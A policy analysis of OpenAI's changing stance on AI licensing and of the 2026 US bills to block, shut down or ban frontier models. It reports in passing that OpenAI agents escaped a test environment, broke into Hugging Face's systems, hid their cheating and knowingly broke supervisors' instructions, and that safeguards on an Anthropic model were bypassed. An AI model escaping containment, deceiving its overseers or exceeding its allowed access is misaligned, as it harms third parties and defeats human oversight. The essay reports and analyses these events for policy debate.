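OpenAI had already asked the new Trump administration for a voluntary system. On 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, sent the White House OpenAI's proposals for a national AI Action Plan. Under them, companies of any size could work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee the arrangement, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, and would offer companies classified information about threats and secure places to test models.

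In return, participating companies would get liability protection, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, with SB 1047 as the example. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year and called them a patchwork that risked bogging down innovation. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress. He described the same arrangement in an interview published by Insurance Journal (2025).

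The offer would have given companies a good reason to let the government test their models, but officials could not have stopped a model that did badly. It could also have left the leading developers with fewer binding duties than before, since they would have been exempt from state rules without accepting federal ones.

Altman had told Hirono in 2023 that licensing was meant for the stage when AI approached AGI. Lehane now wrote that the American AI industry was approaching AGI, but OpenAI was asking for a regulatory system without licences.

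### A mandatory test without a veto

OpenAI moved back towards compulsory regulation in 2026, but not towards a licence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which OpenAI published on 2 June, proposed that the most capable models undergo a federal evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, would do the testing once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend safeguards, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

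Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could go ahead without penalty. If the deadline were 30 days, a developer would wait no longer than that, even if the tests found something alarming. In the earlier example under the 2024 Senate bill, the wait could last up to 294 days, and the bill also gave officials a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticised the deadline and the lack of a veto. It also noted that OpenAI had not defined "severe risk", although the duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers depended on the term.

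Other parts of the plan were stricter than the 2025 offer. Large developers would have to hire independent auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect unreleased models from theft. Certified assessors would examine how developers used highly capable models internally, which most earlier bills had neglected. OpenAI still wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks, but only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. It now opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability.

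*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman took the same position on approval in private. People familiar with his meetings in Washington said he urged lawmakers to reject mandatory federal approval and to fund more testing at the Commerce Department, with experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days before full release. Stanciuc interpreted Altman's visit as an attempt to keep that review voluntary. That interpretation is slightly overstated, because OpenAI had just proposed making evaluations compulsory, though it firmly opposed giving the evaluator a veto.

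Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support similar laws in several states, an approach it called reverse federalism. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company praised California, New York and Illinois for agreeing on published risk assessments and incident reports, and Illinois for adding independent audits. But Lehane argued that states should not run highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks, and that conflicting laws would burden startups. He also cited Altman's proposal for an American-led international forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that followed them.

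### OpenAI's statements on slowing down

By late July Altman also supported slower AI development. After employees of leading AI companies called for tools to pace frontier development, CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* listed him among the industry leaders who agreed with pacing. The same week he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026).

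On 9 September OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wanted governments and developers to agree on when to slow or stop development. He wrote that safety should come first if a company could not meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities. He also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached during testing.

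The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) lists a compulsory alignment test before deployment among OpenAI's requests. Lehane's post describes such a test only as something OpenAI did with Astra before using the model more widely inside the company. A legal requirement to pass a test could work like a licence, whereas OpenAI can change its own procedure.

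Altman gave more detail on 14 September. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported that Altman welcomed a federal framework but would not wait for legislation, or for the antitrust exemption that Amodei wanted so that companies could coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI now wrote safety cases before training runs that it expected to "significantly increase capability". Altman said older company policies had focused on releasing finished models and did not cover development. He accepted that pacing would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

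This partly revived the answer he had given Hawley in 2023, when he said models should meet safety standards before training. Marcus had wanted outside scientists to judge a developer's safety case, but under this policy OpenAI writes the case and decides whether to start the training run. It also decides which runs need a case, by forecasting how capable the new model will be. The policy could delay a risky run, but it does not limit how much larger each run can be than the last.

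The next day Lehane endorsed the independent audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for such a federal mandate, although OpenAI had proposed yearly audits in general terms in June.

### What changed and what stayed the same

| Issue | May–June 2023 | March–May 2025 | June–September 2026 |
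|---|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Licence for the most capable models | "Disastrous" | No power to approve or block a release |
| Government testing | Part of licensing | Voluntary | Mandatory before release, with a deadline |
| Independent audits | Required | Outside testing useful, but no mandate proposed | Required every year |
| Check before training | Safety standards, and possibly a licence | None proposed | Safety cases written by OpenAI |
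| State laws | Not part of the proposal | Preemption for companies that volunteer | Support for some, then federal preemption |

The largest change after 2023 was that Altman and OpenAI's proposals no longer gave the government the power to refuse a license. Altman's support for mandatory testing and audits weakened in 2025 and then returned, so the common description of a shift from regulation to deregulation fits 2025 better than 2026.

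Altman had several of these concerns from the start, including the fear of losing ground to China and the wish to spare small firms. In September 2026, Lehane still wrote that federal rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups. Altman had also proposed licences only for future systems, but by 2026 OpenAI was building those systems.

### Why did Altman drop the licence?

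Competition with China was the reason OpenAI stressed most in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released its R1 model, and Lehane wrote that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Altman told Cruz that the United States was ahead by "not a huge amount of time". Schmitt said China was two to six months behind in language models. If so, a three-month review of each release could erase a two-month lead in products on the market, or halve a six-month one.

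But Altman was already worried about China in 2023, when he supported a licence. DeepSeek may have made the worry more urgent, though Lehane judged R1 to be at best on a par with several American models. In September 2026 he still expected models from around the world to approach the frontier, but he used international competition as an argument for regulation. He wrote that the United States could not win on capability alone if people did not trust AI enough to adopt it.

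The change of administration fits the timing of the 2025 statements better. Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Lehane opened his submission with quotations from Trump and Vice President Vance. Even Schatz, a Democrat, said he knew of nobody on his side of the committee proposing European-style preapproval. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was trying to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". But Trump was still president in 2026, when OpenAI asked for compulsory evaluations while his order made them voluntary. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out that the company also wanted CAISI to lead the testing, a job the White House had given to the National Security Agency. Politics may have influenced what Altman said in 2025, but he was not simply repeating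 the administration's policy a year later.

OpenAI also had more to lose from a licence than in 2023. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by the May 2025 hearing, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Next Web argued that OpenAI already did everything on its September list of proposed rules, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Fortune (2026) raised a similar suspicion in August, after OpenAI asked California to add rules to its AI safety law. Meanwhile, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was helping to fund a political group that campaigned against state AI rules. Stan (2026) argued in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the real contest was over which government would make the rules. However,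 Brockman was using his own money, and OpenAI was supporting some state bills at the time.

Commercial interest is a weak explanation because it can fit almost any position. Critics said OpenAI wanted a licence in 2023 to keep competitors out, and could say it opposed one in 2025 to avoid delays. A better, more specific version is that OpenAI accepts duties it can meet but resists letting officials stop a product it is ready to sell. This closely fits the 2026 proposals. It fits 2023 only if Altman supported a licence because it was still a distant prospect, which nobody outside the company can easily check.

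OpenAI has cited a changed view of the risks, but to explain a narrower decision. Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered some California bills after "the recent jump in capabilities". He also cited Astra and early evidence that AI was accelerating AI research. These reasons can explain why OpenAI returned to supporting compulsory rules in 2026. They cannot explain why Altman rejected prior approval in 2025, and if models have become more dangerous, the case for letting someone block a release is stronger. Altman himself told Schatz that he had changed his position because he had grown more afraid of regulation, rather than because he was less afraid of AI.

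OpenAI's best argument against a veto over releases is that CAISI may not yet be competent to use one. The company's June proposals called for CAISI to build expertise first and take on new duties gradually. This concern is serious, and Blumenthal had shared it in 2023. But it is a reason to delay the veto, as OpenAI proposed to delay mandatory testing, rather than to rule it out.

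## The 2026 bills to block a release or shut down a model

On 12 June 2026, ten days after OpenAI proposed a federal test that could not stop a release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

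The government had used a trade rule because it had no law written for the purpose. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026). Members of Congress then proposed several ways to give officials specific legal power to stop a model. None of the main proposals would have required a developer to get a licence first, and none had become law by early December 2026.

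### Permission and objection

A licence requirement bars a developer from releasing a model until an official approves it, whereas a power to block lets the developer release the model unless an official objects. Either rule can keep a dangerous model off the market, but if the agency has too few staff to reach a decision, the release is held up under a licence requirement and goes ahead under a power to block.

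The default also determines who must produce the evidence. An applicant for a licence must show that its model is safe enough, while an official who wants to block a model must show that it is dangerous. Any doubt therefore counts against release in the first case and in favour of it in the second. The Senate bill of December 2024 was an intermediate case, since it required test results before release but did not require approval.

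### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. Most of the argument was about another clause, which would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that safety groups objected at once.

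In July the two sponsors replaced the draft's rules on advanced models with a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. These companies must file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they may develop or operate such a model. This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill gives officials no power to reject the statement on safety grounds.

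The licence in the bill is for auditors. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report on the company's safety at least every six months. The auditor would also examine models the company used only internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

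The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would not need an auditor's report to do so, and could also act against smaller developers above the compute threshold. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers harm that the model contributes to by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

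The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the catastrophe may be years away. A model that could help someone make a pathogen arguably presents that risk from the day it is finished. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary, narrower meaning. The sponsors could avoid the dispute by specifying how soon the harm must be likely.

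The definitions have a second gap. The secretary can suspend development of a "frontier model", but the bill defines one as a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone has made available or used in commerce. A model still in its first training run may not qualify. The sponsors clearly wanted to cover development, so they would probably want to fix this.

The secretary would act in two stages, starting with a provisional order that would need only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within another 30. The secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but would also run the hearing or appoint an officer to run it.

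A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. The developer could challenge either kind of order in the federal district court in Washington, but a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge would have decided differently. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

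The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have relied on export controls for that reason. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but leave the government without an alternative if the procedure proved too slow or too narrow.

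### Lieu's kill switch

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The bill would require developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down completely.

The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to use those controls after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The department could match its response to the threat, from limiting a model's capabilities to shutting it down completely. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office,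 2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, the threshold would be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. That number would rise automatically as computing got cheaper, although the department would update the definitions every year.

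The revenue test might not cover a company that keeps its best model to itself and sells little else. The Hugging Face break-in that brought the bill publicity involved OpenAI models, one of which was unreleased and so had earned nothing. OpenAI would presumably still meet the test through its other products.

Accounts of the bill differ on how early the department could act. Tom's Hardware describes orders issued when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm", while Lieu's office refers to systems that "could cause" it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) lists loss of control among the incidents that would justify an order, which suggests that the department would need an incident, but not always catastrophic harm, before acting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the department, would write the rules on which companies,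 models and incidents the bill would cover.

Either way, the bill is designed for emergencies. Test results alone would probably not be enough for the department to stop a planned release, but the commerce secretary could act on them under the FRONTIER Act.

### The Senate draft and the push for a vote

In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the dangers of their companies' products, and senators came under pressure to act. Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, were already negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who had questioned Altman in 2023.

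The bill would create a duty of care, requiring AI companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some models. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that federal courts would be involved in blocking a release. That could mean that officials would have to persuade a judge first, or that a company would have to challenge the decision in court afterwards. Stan (2026) describes the second arrangement in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

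The rules would apply to the most advanced models. According to the reports, the American companies that have such models are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so their threshold and standard of evidence were unknown. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

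Four days after Rozen's report, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. The developer could release a model without permission but would have to show, if asked, that it had been careful. This would return part of the burden to the developer, since the government would not have to find the danger unaided.

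By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, did not take part in the negotiations. In October she published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

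Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile asking congressional leaders for a vote on a different bill, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models but would not let the department reject a model for failing. In their letter, which Solender obtained, the senators cited AI agents that had hacked public websites and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and he wanted "a little more process around it".

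Later that month Hawley announced another bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It revives his 2023 preference for lawsuits. At a hearing on 30 September, Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the 2025 bill, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft's evaluators would not need a licence, unlike the auditors in the FRONTIER Act.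 The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The test in Anthropic's draft is worded nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but the draft requires the government to win in court before it can stop a model. The House bill lets the secretary stop a model first and defend the decision in court later.

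### The same release under three rules

Suppose a company has finished training a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and two teams of experts have tested it. One team concludes that the model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The other thinks it adds little to what people can find online. Suppose also that a licensing agency would take 90 days to review the model, and that under the other two rules, officials would need 30 days after release to study the results and decide to act.

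| | Licence to release | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must make the case | The company, to the agency | The commerce secretary, in a departmental hearing and then in court if challenged | The government, to a court |
| Can the company release on day 0? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What happens on day 30 | The review continues | The secretary orders the model off the market | The government goes to court |
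| Who benefits from an unresolved dispute | Those who want the model withheld | At first the secretary, whose order stays in force | The company, unless the judge grants a temporary order |
| Wait for a model that nobody objects to | 90 days | None | None |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the provisional order would expire on day 75. If the secretary issued a final order just before then, the final order could last until about day 165. By that point, the model would have been on sale for 30 days and off the market for 135, and a renewal could keep it off for another 90. The company could return the model to the market sooner by winning its hearing or fixing the problem.

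The FRONTIER Act therefore puts less of a burden on the government than one might expect from simply comparing it with licensing. The secretary needs evidence to issue an order, but once the order is in force, the company has to wait for a hearing or persuade a court that the order was unreasonable. Anthropic's draft leaves more of the burden on the government, which would probably lose if its case were inconclusive.

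If companies released 20 such models in a year, a 90-day licensing review would delay them by a combined 1,800 days, with most of that delay falling on harmless models. If the secretary instead blocked only one of the 20, for 135 days, the total would be 135 days.

The delay under a licence would keep the dangerous model off the market for the 30 days it would otherwise have been on sale. If the model ran on the company's own computers, the damage in that time might be small. But if the company had published the model for download, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, and probably not a stranger who already had a copy.

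The auditors in the FRONTIER Act could shorten or close this gap, since they would see the largest companies' models before release and the secretary could act on their warnings immediately. Much would depend on how good the auditors were. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's similar plan for private assessors, noted that there were only about five frontier developers and that government testers might be faster and more independent.

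A power to block a release also depends on an official willing to use it. The commerce secretary serves under the president, who in September 2026 did not believe the danger existed.

### Objections and replies

Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass.

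Johnson's objection to a moratorium does not apply to these bills, since none would stop AI development in general. Trump's point about existing powers is stronger, because his administration had taken two models off the market in June without a new law. But Lieu wrote that the government had improvised with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic's experience supports him, because the company had to cut off American users whom the order did not cover.

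The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, AI executives met Trump and Johnson and signed what Trump called a "morally binding" commitment to safety values. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the next day that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments alone.

Industry groups, civil society groups and labour organisations all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. TechRepublic warned that if the government shut down a model under Lieu's bill, businesses would lose the services they had built on it. Throttling or limiting access might reduce the disruption. Moran presented the bill as compatible with progress, saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

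Safety groups mostly supported Lieu's bill but were divided over the one from Obernolte and Trahan. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Trahan's office replied that the main state laws on frontier models would become federal law and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

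The sponsors compromised in July by narrowing the preemption of state law. The FRONTIER Act would preempt new state duties on developers in only three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. A California law on summaries of training data, which the June draft would have overridden, would probably survive. But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit on preemption, so the narrower version would be permanent unless Congress changed it. Some reports in September still gave the period as three years.

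The changes won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, who had been concerned about the earlier draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the bill's reporting rules but complained that the government could see a lot and "still only act on large events". For example, a developer would have 72 hours to report a model that had seriously deceived the developer to get around its controls, but the secretary could stop that model only after also finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

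A coalition of safety and consumer groups set out its minimum demands in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Carson's organisation, ARI (2026). It wanted binding government standards, independent audits of the models, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would meet the first two demands at least in part, but not the third. The day before the letter, Trahan had said that her bill should "just be the start".

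The House did not vote on it that month. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the election.

### Could an order slow development?

The FRONTIER Act sets no limit on the growth of compute or capability. Its time limits apply only to how long orders last, and developers would not have to wait between models. A company could make its next training run ten times larger if the secretary found no imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also let officials raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it as methods improve.

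An order could still slow one company considerably. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the blocked model's outputs. Developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against one model could delay its successor. Other companies could continue at full speed. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, rivals' runs would become about 1.8 times as large during a 135-day suspension.

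Lieu's bill refers to speed more directly, with powers to "throttle" a model or order a "slow down", but these terms apply to a model that is already running. The department could make that model work more slowly or do less while its developer trained a more capable one. The reported terms of the Senate draft and the test in Anthropic's draft likewise depend on how dangerous a model is, not on how fast its developer is advancing.

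## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw a whole class of AI and halt work on the most advanced systems until a new government department had written rules for them. No senator had defended a halt to AI development at the May 2023 hearing, and other bills in 2026 would have let officials act against one dangerous model at a time. Once the rules were written, companies would need the department's permission to build or sell the most advanced systems.

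### What the bill would ban

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways and would permanently ban both kinds of system, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). One definition covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The other covers any system capable of planning and bringing about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

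The first definition depends on which humans and which tasks a court uses for comparison. Leading chatbots may already beat a typical adult at most written tasks, but beating the best expert in every field is much harder. An earlier summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. Its ban would have covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, including AI only as capable as people, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

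A ban on superintelligence alone would apply only once somebody had built it, when enforcing the law might be impossible. The bill therefore also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a single one is enough. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe these traits:

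- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

The act would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even inside a company. It would therefore cover internal use that the Senate bills of 2024 and 2025 did not cover. The ban on possession could also affect anyone who had downloaded an open model with one of the traits.

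### The pause and the new department

The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the other federal bills. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs about $7 million, so the pause would affect many companies besides the leaders. Grok 4's training run was about 50 times as large.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This partly answers Altman's 2023 question about what would happen after a six-month pause, because this pause would last until the rules existed. But it has no fixed end date. It would last longer if the department struggled to hire experts, and a president could prolong it by leaving the department's posts empty.

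Developers could still improve models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. If better methods kept cutting the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, a training run just below the threshold would match one that uses 10^26 operations today after about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). The pause would therefore hold back the leading companies most in about its first two years.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. A scientific and technical board would advise the department. These requirements are close to what Altman and Bengio asked for in 2023, and much stricter than the federal test without a veto that OpenAI proposed in June 2026.

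| Part of the bill | Which tool it is | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Absolute ceiling on capability | Only if Congress changed the law |
| Ban on precursor traits | A lower absolute ceiling | Apparently the same |
| Halt to work on systems at or above 10^25 operations | Pause, but without the fixed length of a calendar pause | When the department is staffed and has set rules |
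| Company charter | Licence for the developer | No end date |
| Plans submitted before development | Registration, or a licence to train if officials can reject the plan | No end date |
| Approval before deployment | Licence for each system, and a release gate | No end date |

None of these parts limits the growth of training runs. Once the pause ended, a company with a charter could make its next training run a hundred times larger if the department's rules allowed it and the new system had none of the banned traits. The condition on traits may matter more than the department's rules, because if today's leading models already have a precursor trait, their developers still could not build on them after the pause ended.

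### Does Claude have a precursor trait?

The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Anthropic's Claude models are a useful test case because the company both sells them to the public and uses them in its own research.

According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Claude can "automate" research if that means taking over any part of the work, but so can a simple program that tries out different training settings overnight. Claude did not meet the stricter definition of doing all the work in August.

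A regulator could set the line at half the work. The share rose by an average of five percentage points a month, and at that pace would reach half in about January 2027. A company could stay below the line by having its staff supervise the AI more closely, without making the model less capable.

"Accelerate" has to be measured differently. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling, it would have raised the rate of improvement by between 50 and 100 per cent.

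Many people would call that a great acceleration, but the estimate covers all of a company's AI use, including any unreleased models, while the bill would ban individual systems. A regulator could isolate one model's contribution by giving the model to some researchers and not to others, then comparing their progress. The second group would presumably still use older AI tools, so the result would depend on which tools the regulator chose.

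A regulator could therefore apply this trait to Claude, but only after deciding how much automation or acceleration is too much. Sanders and Casar said in a September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

### Would it make existing AI illegal?

Reason used that sentence against the bill, arguing that by the sponsors' own account the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now. The press release also said that models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", which is another trait the bill lists. A judge would not have to accept a press release as proof, but this is the best argument against the bill as written. The deception trait may be even broader, since a model that can bluff in a card game can deceive humans.

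Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". The pause would not cover all systems because it has a compute threshold, but the precursor ban, as Reason describes it, covers any system with a listed trait. The sponsors could narrow the ban by requiring a measured level of danger for each trait, or by applying it only to systems more capable than those already on sale.

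Some violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is generally reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it. Because the bill's sponsors have said publicly that leading models might have a listed trait, an engineer who kept working on one would struggle to claim they didn't know. Under the FRONTIER Act, by comparison, only wilful violations could lead to prison.

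Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it, before they had published the text. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the country might need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and certainly needed an agency. He objected to the ban being permanent and unilateral. Congress could repeal even a permanent ban if researchers learned to control superintelligence, but under the bill, those who wanted to build it would have to win that vote.

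The unilateral pause is harder to defend. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the pause would start whether or not any were reached. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If foreign developers shared his view, an American ban might lead them to work faster.

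### The case for the brakes

The sponsors' main argument is that AI companies admit they do not fully control what they are building. Sanders said that "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control it is irresponsible" to let them make their products more advanced. He feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar said no other industry relied on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

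Their announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, looking for answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of systems well short of superintelligence. It supports a pause and stricter testing more directly than a permanent ban, because it does not show that the problem is unsolvable.

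Some employees of AI companies supported the bill. In Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

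Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities. Sanders continued to campaign for it. According to Newsweek, he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban.

### Casar's narrower ban

In November Casar proposed a shorter bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI that then does the same. He posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate. He later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might even attract Republicans.

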